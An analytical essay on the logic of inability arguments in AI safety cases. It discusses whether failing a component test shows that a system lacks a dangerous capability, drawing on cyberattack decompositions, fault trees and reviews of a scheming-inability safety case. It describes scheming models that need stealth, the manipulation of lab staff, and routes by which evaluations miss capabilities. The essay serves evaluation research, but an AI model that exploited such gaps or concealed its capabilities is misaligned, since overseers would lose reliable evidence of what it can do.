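# Whether lacking a component capability shows that an AI system lacks a dangerous composite capability

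## The inference and the premises it needs

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Many evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a pathogen, break into a computer network, or talk an employee into handing over a password. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

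Most dangerous acts involve several parts. For example, to run a cyberattack from start to finish without human help, a system would typically have to find a weakness, exploit it, move through the network and avoid notice. The ability to complete such a task is a *composite capability*. A *component capability* is the ability to do one part of the task, or a skill that the task draws on. A *decomposition* is a stated division of a composite capability into components. Evaluators often conclude that a system lacks a composite capability because it failed a test of one component.

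Evaluators have practical reasons to test components or substitutes instead of the whole capability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that it would be dangerous to test directly whether an AI system can develop a bioweapon, so developers use *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that stand in for the real capability. Other tests are expensive, such as a realistic test of manipulation, which needs human subjects. Some complete tasks are also too hard for the system being tested. If it scores zero on a complete cyberattack, evaluators learn little about how far it is from succeeding, whereas scores on component tasks and easier versions can show a margin. A *component test* tests one part in isolation, while an *end-to-end test* has the system attempt the whole task in one environment.

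### The argument in numbered form

Written out, the reasoning from a missing part to an impossible whole has three premises.

1. *Necessity premise.* Every way of completing the whole task W requires component C at level t or above.
2. *Absence premise.* The system lacks C at level t.
3. *No-substitute premise.* In the setting considered, nothing else (a tool, a person, another model, later training) will supply C at level t.
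4. *Conclusion.* The system cannot complete W in that setting.

The argument is a modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P. P is "the system completes W in this setting" and Q is "C at level t is available, from the system or from somewhere else". The necessity premise gives "if P then Q". The absence premise rules out the system as a source of C, and the no-substitute premise rules out every other source, so together they give "not Q". The argument is therefore valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

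Suppose someone fails her driving test, and an employer infers that she cannot deliver a parcel across town that afternoon. She might go by bicycle, in which case the necessity premise is false. She might ask her brother to drive, in which case the no-substitute premise is false. She might have failed only because the examiner's car was unfamiliar, and drive well in her own, in which case the absence premise is false. Or she might drive too badly to pass the test but well enough for two miles of quiet streets. Which premise fails in this last case depends on the level t. If t is the examiner's standard, the delivery does not require it, so the necessity premise fails. If t is the standard the trip requires, she meets it, so the absence premise fails.

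The same gaps exist in AI evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, state the necessity premise: a proxy task supports a safety argument only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. An unanticipated alternative path would undo the argument. They think evaluators might be able to justify the premise for human misuse, given enough knowledge of how attackers work. They do not see how to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, since such systems may reach the goal in ways no human would.

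Validity also depends on C and t meaning the same thing in every premise, which is easy to lose track of in practice. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that a model covertly pursuing its own objectives would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then claimed that the model lacked at least one of them. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, disputed both claims. They found historical accidents in which severe harm followed without anything like expert concealment, so they considered the necessity of stealth unproven. They also judged that the tests moderately confirmed a lack of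 top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed a lack of the stealth that matters in deployment. The necessity premise is about stealth in deployment, so the argument is invalid if the absence premise is only about stealth on those tasks.

### The converse, and the claim that the whole is unlikely

The inference concludes that a system lacks a composite capability W because it lacks a component capability C. It does not establish the converse, that a system with every component also has W, which needs separate evidence. A driver may be competent at steering, braking and reading road signs separately but still be unable to cope with a busy roundabout. So an evaluator who accepts that C is necessary for W, and sees the system pass the test of C, may still not know whether it has W.

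"Cannot" is also stronger than "probably will not". *A Logic of Inability* (2026), a paper in formal logic, illustrates the difference with a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter, not just unwilling. An AI system may have every ability an attack requires but rarely attempt one, or attempt it often but rarely succeed. Rare success offers much less protection than inability when someone can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

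For many decisions, the weaker claim would be enough. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe over a deployment period is below an acceptable threshold, with 0.1% as their example. But that probability covers all the attempts made during the period, and deriving it from a low score on a component test requires further assumptions.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

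An *inability argument* holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that evaluators make this argument implicitly every time they treat a capability test as evidence of safety. Clymer and colleagues illustrate it and three alternatives with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond: he is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), he is in jail (control), he is not the sort of person who steals (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

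Their standard structure for an inability argument has six lines.

1. A red team, i.e. people whose job is to think like attackers, has identified strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. To picture "unrestricted", Clymer and colleagues suggest imagining that the developer has released the model openly.

2. The red team has designed proxy tasks with the intention that a system which fails them cannot carry out those strategies. This is the necessity premise, and intention is all the line contains. One of the paper's own illustrations pairs the strategy of surviving and replicating profitably on the internet with the proxy of setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. An AI system could surely earn money some other way.

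3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which is further training aimed at the task, for example on recordings of humans doing it. Here the evaluators assert absence.

4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have. Effort of this kind, whether through training, prompts, tools or extra computing power, goes by the name of *elicitation*. If it falls short, a failed test may show only that the evaluators did not find the ability. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning can do this job.

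5. The systems will remain incapable throughout the deployment period, even as they learn or as people modify them. A model that cannot design a biological weapon today might, after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infer the steps it was missing.

6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users and with the AI systems at finding strategies. The hard case is the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task, so the developer must argue that better ones would still leave the system well short of danger, or else monitor progress and reassess.

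The argument does not state the no-substitute premise on its own line. The fifth line covers later training and the sixth covers better scaffolds, but the argument accounts for a person doing the missing part by hand only if the red team included such a person in one of its strategies. If it did not, the argument has a gap that readers can't see from its written form.

Clymer and colleagues rate evaluations of this kind as practical and potentially strong evidence. They also say the evaluations scale poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute also expects confidence in an inability argument to fall as test results approach the danger threshold. The institute's worked example concerns cyber risk, and OpenAI has applied a rule based on three skills in the same field.

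### Direct and indirect tests

Evidence for inability comes in two kinds, which Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, distinguish for the case of an AI system that tries to manipulate the staff of the company that built it. In a direct argument, evaluators put the system in scenarios close to its deployment, give it every incentive to manipulate people, and find that it fails. As an example of a sufficient result they offer 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task in the suite. (That is a claim of improbability, so the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to it.)

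In an indirect argument, evaluators show that the system lacks a skill that they assume manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three such skills: situational awareness, strategic planning, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They consider indirect arguments generally weaker than direct ones, because indirect arguments also assume that the decomposition covers every mechanism the system might use. That assumption may not hold for their own list because, as they point out, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. For example, a model with a sophisticated theory of mind and little ability to plan might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They advise relying on direct arguments where possible and adding indirect ones where necessary.

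The inference from a missing component is an indirect argument in this sense. It depends on knowing which skills the task requires, whereas a direct test does not. But even in a direct test, a simulated office with paid volunteers is a proxy for a real company, and the evaluator has to assume that a system which fails in the simulation would also fail in the company.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

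The absence premise is that a system lacks a capability, so its meaning depends on what it means to have one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea in the philosophy of action, that being able to do something means succeeding at it if one tries. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of test items whenever it "tries" to do X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has a will.

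They offer a behavioural test for that. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will get this sum right without adding, but will answer wrongly when 23 becomes 24.

The words "at least one set of background conditions" make capability much easier to establish than to deny. One arrangement in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the capability. To show that the model lacks the capability, an evaluator has to claim that *no* arrangement would work, having tried only a few. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, take a similar position from a policy perspective, arguing that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds.

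The condition about trying affects how to score a test. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual training against harmful outputs mostly reduces how often a model tries to produce them and leaves its ability to produce them largely intact. On their account, evaluators should discard items the model did not attempt, so a refusal to write malicious code is no evidence that the model cannot write it.

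The definition also requires deciding where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat the software around it as background, though they allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. Suppose a model finds software flaws only when it has a particular analysis tool. One evaluator will say the tool brought out an ability the model already had, which makes the absence premise false. Another will say the tool supplied an ability the model lacked, which makes the no-substitute premise false. For safety, it hardly matters which premise fails. The problem arises when the tool is tested under neither premise, because the people testing the model regard it as somebody else's concern. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records an objection of this sort to an inability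 argument about stealth, which is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add an ability that was absent in the model under test. Its table lists the objection as open and rates it "high".

The word "reliably" does not specify the level t, which still has to be set. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer can cause a failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task within a given computing budget. Above δ, the model solves the task reliably. Below ε, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall between the two thresholds. A failed component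 test usually places the model somewhere below δ. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. For those capabilities, the absence premise needs evidence that the model is below ε.

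## How dangerous capabilities are divided into parts

To argue that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability because it lacks one part of it, an evaluator needs a list of the parts. Security researchers have drawn up several such lists for cyberattacks, mostly to help defenders, and evaluators of AI systems have borrowed them. The lists differ in what counts as a part, which can be a stage of the attack, a technique, a skill, or a resource the attacker needs.

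### Stages and techniques

The best-known division into stages is the *kill chain*, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They adapted it from US military doctrine on how to find and strike a target. An intrusion into a computer network has seven stages in their model:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses targets.
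2. Weaponization: the attacker combines malicious software with a means of getting it to run.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the package to the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the target's machine.
5. Installation: the code sets up lasting access.
6. Command and control: the machine opens a channel to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, which is usually to copy data out.

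Hutchins and colleagues explain that the military process is a "chain" because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". They apply the same idea to intrusions. An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who stops one stage stops the attack. This makes each of the seven stages necessary for a single attempt to succeed, but failing at a stage in one attempt doesn't show that the attacker lacks the ability to complete it. In their illustration, defenders block an attacker's delivery in December, and in March the attacker returns with the same exploit and a new means of delivery that gets around the earlier defences.

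The security company CrowdStrike notes in *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?* that attackers often skip or combine stages, particularly early ones. An attacker can also complete a stage without the skill its name suggests. Hutchins and colleagues say that an automated tool typically does the weaponization, and that exploitation sometimes means fooling a user instead of finding a flaw in software. A system that is bad at finding flaws might therefore still complete the exploitation stage.

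MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, instead divides attacks into tactics and techniques. Its catalogue, ATT&CK, began in 2013 as a record of how skilled intruders behaved inside Windows networks. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a *tactic* is the reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may not include all of them, so a system that could not carry out one tactic might still complete an attack.

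The number of parts in the catalogue also depends on MITRE's editorial decisions. The April 2026 version has 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That version replaced one tactic, Defense Evasion, with two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, by the software company Elastic, explains that the split is based on whether the attacker intends to avoid notice or to disable the defences. A model that could do neither would have lacked one tactic before the change and two after it, even with the same abilities.

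MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from public reports of real attacks, so the catalogue grows as attackers change their methods. In the October 2026 version, MITRE added techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. An evaluator can use a catalogue like this to see which known techniques a set of tests leaves out, but it can't show that no other techniques exist.

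### One attack, four lists

The other two divisions are by skill and by resource. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied past incidents and grouped their tests under four skills that the incidents had required. OpenAI's three-skill rule also divides by skill. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sort attackers by resources into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical knowledge to a well-resourced state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation lasting years. The four lowest tiers all have budgets of up to $1,000, so they differ in experience.

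Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network through a deceptive email and copies its customer records. The four approaches divide this attack into different parts.

| What counts as a part | Parts of this attack |
|---|---|
| Stage (kill chain) | reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, actions on objectives |
| Tactic (ATT&CK) | initial access, execution, stealth, credential access, lateral movement, exfiltration |
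| Skill (Rodriguez and colleagues) | information gathering, malware development, vulnerability exploitation, operational security |
| Resource (Goemans and colleagues) | experience, money, time, tools |

The ability to go unnoticed, for example, is a tactic in ATT&CK and comes under operational security in the list of skills. It is not one of the seven stages of the kill chain, though an intruder may need it during several of them. The list of resources includes it only indirectly, as experience. An evaluator who found that a model could not hide its activity would therefore report a missing part when using ATT&CK or the list of skills, but not when using the kill chain.

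Money appears only in the list of resources, and an attacker can use it to pay for what they cannot do themselves. A division by resources is a good guide to who could carry out an attack, but a poor basis for claiming that a particular skill is necessary.

The lists also differ in how broad their parts are. Describing a part more broadly usually strengthens the necessity premise but weakens the absence premise, and describing it more narrowly usually does the reverse. For example, most intrusions plausibly require getting code to run on someone else's machine, so the necessity premise is relatively easy to defend for that part. But there are hundreds of ways to do it, and to establish the absence premise an evaluator would have to show that the system can't manage any of them. Breaking a particular kind of encryption is a narrower part. An evaluator can test it in an afternoon and may be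 confident that the system can't do it, but few attacks depend on it.

### From an objective to a test result

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the AI Security Institute, show how dividing a capability into parts supports a safety argument. They provide a five-level template for arguing that an AI system is unable to pose a cyber risk.

The *objective* is the claim the developer wants to establish, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably.

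A *risk model* describes one way the harm could come about, specifying an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, an AI model helps a technically minded person with little knowledge of security to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the energy supply. "Helps" here means that, with the AI model, the person performs as well as someone in a higher tier, such as a junior security professional.

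The developer then chooses *proxy tasks*. In the example, these are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Each suite has a threshold based on how well people in the different tiers perform.

The *evaluation setting* is how the developer runs the tasks. The model may work alone, with occasional help from an evaluator, or as an assistant to human volunteers. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test the model working alone even when the concern is human misuse, because a technically skilled attacker could use the model to build an automated agent that does more than the attacker could do by chatting with the model.

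At the bottom is the *result*, for example that the system scored no higher than a junior professional on the suite for finding weaknesses.

Two kinds of inference connect these levels, and each relies on an extra assumption, called a *side-claim*. *Decomposition* breaks a claim into claims about its constituents, as when the developer replaces "no cyber risk" with a separate claim of no risk from each kind of attack. The side-claim is that the breakdown is complete. The developer also has to assume that many individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when "the system is poor at finding weaknesses in real infrastructure" becomes "the system failed this suite of challenges". The side-claim is that the suite and test conditions represent the real world.

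Decomposing a risk is different from decomposing a capability, though the two are easily confused. To show that a burglar can't steal the jewellery from a house, one could list the ways in (door, window, skylight) and show that each is secure. This argument fails if the list leaves out the cellar. One could instead list what the burglar has to do (get in, find the jewellery, carry it away) and show that he can't do one of those things, because the jewellery is in a safe he can't open or move. This argument holds even if the list omits a step, such as getting past the dog, provided that the burglar has to get into the safe. Goemans and colleagues' list of risk models is a list of ways in, so it has to be complete. A list of component capabilities can be incomplete, but the evaluator has to show that every route requires the component the system lacks, which again requires knowing the routes.

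The template is less clear about how the two suites of challenges combine. Goemans and colleagues call the proxy tasks adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. On one reading, failing one suite is enough, which assumes that an attack requires both finding weaknesses and exploiting them. On the other, the system must fail both suites, which rests on the weaker assumption that an attack requires at least one of the two skills. The difference matters for a model that cannot find new weaknesses but can exploit those that other people have published, because its results would rule out concern only on the first reading.

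Goemans and colleagues' definition of a proxy task is also weaker than the argument requires. They define it as a task on which performance correlates with performance on the real capability. But people with large vocabularies tend to be good at crosswords, and someone who can't finish a crossword may still have a large vocabulary. A correlation makes failure on the proxy some evidence of inability, but it doesn't establish the necessity that Barnett and Thiergart require.

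### Conventional and novel attacks

Before listing any risk models, Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which rely on well-understood techniques already in use, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody yet knows. This division covers every attack by definition, because the novel category includes whatever the conventional one leaves out, but it doesn't identify what the novel attacks might be.

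On the conventional side, a developer can list risk models from past experience. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest", which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a system cannot help with those, they think, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that a system must succeed at easy attacks before it can succeed at hard ones. The assumption is reasonable for people, who usually learn the basics first, but an AI system may be able to do something experts find difficult while failing at something they find simple. Goemans and colleagues also note that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list may omit them. This is a *defeater*, a stated reason why a step in the argument might fail, and they suggest working with national security authorities to reduce the problem.

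For novel attacks, no list is possible, and the template does not try to show inability by testing. The developer instead promises to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come faster than the developer could respond, that monitoring may miss what people do with an openly released model, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. So even if every test goes as hoped, the tests establish inability only for conventional attacks.

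### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues published their framework in March 2025 to identify which parts of an attack AI might make much easier, so that defenders could decide where to focus. They thought the main risk was that AI would speed up stages that had been slow, or reduce the expertise needed for stages that had required rare skills.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on records of other attacks. It identifies seven typical patterns, or archetypes: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (an attack on databases behind websites), attacks through previously unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages). These were chosen because they were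 common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The patterns overlap, since phishing is a way into a network and malware is a tool to use there. One of the paper's examples of phishing is a ransomware attack, and ransomware is a kind of malware. The seven are a sample of important attacks, so an evaluator could not treat them as a complete list of routes.

To find the *bottlenecks*, the expensive parts of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues first reviewed a large set of detailed incident records. They then asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen major past attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. For each stage of the kill chain, the experts estimated the days of labour and the money that a colleague of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the labour into dollars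 at a salary of $500,000 a year and classed any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%, while installation was a bottleneck in two and averaged about 3%. Some of the averages depend heavily on which attacks are in the sample. For example, actions on objectives averaged 17.6% of the resources, but 11% without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

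Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. Each challenge drew on at least one bottleneck skill, and the model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of twelve hard ones. It solved a hard challenge but failed half of the easy ones, which is a small example of why the "easiest first" assumption is uncertain.

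The model succeeded in 40% of challenges in operational security, 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". These scores are for an experimental model from early 2025 working under a tight limit on commands, and they do not show what models could do by late 2026.

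### Why a bottleneck need not be a necessary part

A bottleneck is a part of a task that takes a lot of resources, but the task may still be possible without it. The reception is the most expensive part of many weddings, for example, but the couple could marry without one. They do need a registrar, even though the fee is small. So these results are not enough to establish that the model cannot carry out an attack, even if exploitation is a bottleneck and the model is bad at it.

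The experts estimated the cost of repeating the attacks as they had happened, not the cost of the cheapest route to the same end, so a stage that took a third of the budget might have been avoidable. Installation was rarely a bottleneck, but an attack that depends on returning to the same machine for months may be impossible without it. If evaluators tested only bottlenecks, they could overlook a low-cost part that the attack required and the system lacked.

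A stage can also become a bottleneck because another stage gets cheaper. Suppose the average shares described a single attack, and an AI tool made weaponization free. The total cost would fall by about 36%, and every other stage would make up a larger share of the remainder. Exploitation would rise from just under 10% to about 15%, and delivery from about 8% to 13%. Both would then count as bottlenecks, although neither would cost more than before. Whether a part is necessary does not depend in this way on the price of the others.

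The effort a task takes also depends on who does it. Rodriguez and colleagues' figures are for a human expert at Google. Reading thousands of pages about a target takes a person weeks and a language model minutes. Keeping a long sequence of commands free of errors would be routine for the expert but was a common point of failure for the Gemini model. A list of the tasks that take people the most effort may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for an AI system.

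Bottlenecks are still informative about *uplift*, the extra help that a model gives to an attacker who has other means. If the model is poor at the stages that take the most resources, the attacker saves little by using it. Rodriguez and colleagues set out to answer this question about uplift, which is often the one that matters for human misuse. But low uplift does not show that the attack cannot happen.

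### Parts of an explanation and parts of a system

All of these divisions describe what a system or a person does during an attack, not what is inside an AI model. The philosopher Robert Cummins explained the difference in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He wrote that scientists often explain what a complex system can do by analysing a capacity into other, usually simpler, capacities, which produce the original when the system exercises them in an organised way. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and they do their tasks in the right order. Cummins calls this organisation the "program".

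Cummins points out that the simpler capacities that make up a complex one need not belong to separate components the way they do on an assembly line. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe whose steps need no special ability. The recipe explains how the cook manages it, but the whole cook performs every step, and no separate part of the cook is responsible for stirring or pouring.

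The stages of an attack chain, such as reconnaissance, are things a whole model does. Their usefulness as headings gives no reason to think that a neural network contains a separate mechanism for each one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the Gemini model often made simple syntax errors in its commands or got stuck trying minor variations of the same approach. A weakness like that could lower the score on several skills. An evaluator who counted four low scores as four independent weaknesses would overestimate how far the model was from succeeding, because a single improvement might raise all four.

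Cummins argues that a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the whole. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, but as a source of rhythm in an explanation of the noises the body makes. He argues that the second analysis is accurate but hardly worth making, because the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole and their organisation explains little. So people choose an analysis according to what they want to explain, and some choices are better than others. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to show where a defender could intervene, and Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to show where AI could save an attacker money. Neither group was trying to identify the abilities an attacker needs.

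A part can have a function without being necessary. Cummins made this point against earlier philosophers who had tried to define functions in terms of necessary conditions. The heart's function is to circulate blood, but surgeons can keep blood circulating with an artificial pump. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, but a person can do without it as long as the right kidney works. Cummins says that if blood is circulating, we can infer at most that something is circulating it. This inference is safe because "something that circulates blood" is broad enough to cover both hearts and pumps. Inferring that there is a heart would give a doctor something specific to test, but the inference could be wrong because a substitute might be circulating the blood.

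## When a part is necessary for the whole

Reliability engineers have an exact way of working out whether a machine can run without one of its parts. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of a cooling system that sends water to a nuclear reactor through one valve and either of two pumps. No water gets through if the valve sticks shut, but if one pump stops, the other keeps the water flowing. The system therefore needs the valve and at least one pump, but it doesn't need either pump in particular. The same reasoning gives a precise meaning to the claim that a cyberattack requires a particular ability.

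### The exact condition

Each part has the value 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. A *structure function* takes these values and returns 1 if the whole works and 0 if it does not. For an AI system, a part "works" if the system has that component capability at the level the task requires, and the whole "works" if the system can complete the task. This is a simplification, because real abilities come in degrees.

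The function is *monotone* if adding a working part never stops the whole from working. That is a reasonable assumption about abilities, because a system does not have to use every ability it has.

*Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* (2008) formally defines path sets and cut sets. A *path set* is a set of parts such that the whole works whenever all of them work. A *cut set* is a set of parts such that the whole fails whenever all of them fail. A path set or cut set is *minimal* if it contains no smaller set of the same kind. In the cooling system, the minimal path sets are {valve, pump 1} and {valve, pump 2}, and the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}.

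A part is necessary if and only if it belongs to every minimal path set or, equivalently, forms a cut set by itself. If every minimal path set includes the part, a system that lacks it cannot complete the task. If some minimal path set does not include it, a system with all the parts in that set can complete the task without it.

*Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) gives the more general rule that every minimal cut set shares at least one member with every minimal path set. This means that a set of missing parts prevents the whole only if it breaks every route to it, and a single missing part can do that only if every route requires it.

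Some structures have no necessary part, even though every way of making them work requires several parts. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) includes an example with five parts and four minimal path sets: {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. No part appears in all four. If a dangerous task had this structure, a system could fail any one of the five component tests and still complete the task.

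### A worked example

Suppose the task, W, is to steal a company's customer records, and evaluators know of two routes. An intruder could find a flaw in the company's software (B), write code to exploit it (C), then locate and copy the records inside the network (A). Or the intruder could trick an employee into revealing a password (D), log in, and then locate and copy the records (A). In symbols:

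W = (A and B and C) or (A and D)

The minimal path sets are {A, B, C} for the software route and {A, D} for the password route. A cut set is a set of parts whose absence makes both routes fail. If A is missing, both fail. If A is present, both fail only if D is missing and B or C is missing too. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A}, {B, D} and {C, D}.

A system that lacks A cannot complete W by either route. A system that lacks only B, the ability to find software flaws, can still use the password route, so showing that it lacks B does not rule out W. Showing that it also can't trick employees does rule out W. An inability argument can therefore succeed even if none of the missing parts is necessary on its own, as long as they form a cut set, a set whose absence blocks every route.

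Now suppose someone discovers another route. A supplier keeps a backup of the records. An intruder could identify the supplier (E) and persuade its support staff to send a copy (F) without entering the company's network.

| | Two known routes | After the discovery of {E, F} |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal path sets | {A, B, C}, {A, D} | {A, B, C}, {A, D}, {E, F} |
| Minimal cut sets | {A}, {B, D}, {C, D} | {A, E}, {A, F}, {B, D, E}, {B, D, F}, {C, D, E}, {C, D, F} |
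| Necessary parts | A | none |

The AI system has not changed, and the test that found A missing was accurate, but A is no longer necessary. To rule out W again, the evaluator would have to show that the system lacks A and also lacks either E or F.

Finding a new route can make a part unnecessary, but it cannot make one necessary. A necessary part stays necessary if the new route also requires it. For example, if the supplier had kept its backup inside the company's network, the intruder would still have needed A.

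### Fault trees and attack trees

Engineers use *fault trees* to work out which combinations of faults would cause an accident. They put the accident at the top of a diagram and work down to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, while an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together. In the cooling example, the top event, "no water reaches the reactor", occurs if the valve fails closed OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 both fail.

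Vesely and colleagues wrote their handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on a course that began in 1975. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), it became the leading technical source on fault tree analysis. NASA had largely stopped calculating risks after an early estimate put the chance of a successful mission unacceptably low, and resumed only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

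Fault-tree terminology can be confusing when an evaluator applies it to attacks. If the top event is a successful attack, the smallest combinations of events that cause it are the attacker's routes. A fault-tree analyst would call these minimal cut sets because they are the ways the defence can fail, but they are also the path sets of the attack, meaning the ways it can succeed.

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses similar diagrams to analyse security. The attacker's goal is at the top, with different ways of achieving it underneath. In his example, an attacker who wants to open a safe could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to both get the owner to say it and overhear the conversation. The analyst marks each basic step as possible or impossible. A goal with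 alternatives is possible if any alternative is, whereas a goal that requires several steps is possible only if all of them are.

Schneier also drew a tree for reading an email encrypted with the program PGP. It includes many ways to read the email without breaking the encryption. An attacker could record the victim's keystrokes, film the screen, or guess the passphrase, which is usually much easier than guessing the encryption key. So even if evaluators proved that an AI system can't break the encryption, they could be wrong to conclude that it can't read the email.

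An attack tree that omits a required step can make the attack look easier than it is, and one that omits a whole route can make it look harder. Adding a forgotten route can change the verdict from "impossible" to "possible", but not the reverse. Schneier gives a set of alternatives the cost of the cheapest one, so adding a forgotten alternative can lower the cost but not raise it. An evaluator who misses routes will therefore tend to declare capable systems incapable.

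Schneier advises analysts to have other people add attacks to a tree, perhaps over several months, and admits there is always a chance they forgot one. A forgotten attack matters less to a defender, because the weaknesses already found are still worth fixing. But an evaluator who concludes that a system is incapable may be wrong because of a single forgotten route.

Vesely and colleagues also warn that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. Suppose an engineer considers only faults with a probability of about one in a thousand, and adds a backup so that the system fails only if two of them occur together. The calculated risk falls to about one in a million. But if the engineer has ignored other faults with a probability of about one in ten thousand, the true risk is about a hundred times higher than calculated. An inability argument can go wrong in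 the same way. Once an evaluator is fairly sure that a system lacks A, further tests of A add little if there is a substantial chance that the system can achieve the dangerous capability without A.

Vesely and colleagues prefer to analyse failures partly because, in practice, a system can generally fail in fewer ways than it can succeed. An evaluator making an inability argument has to rule out every way of succeeding at the task, and there may be more of these than ways of failing.

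### Three grounds for calling a part necessary

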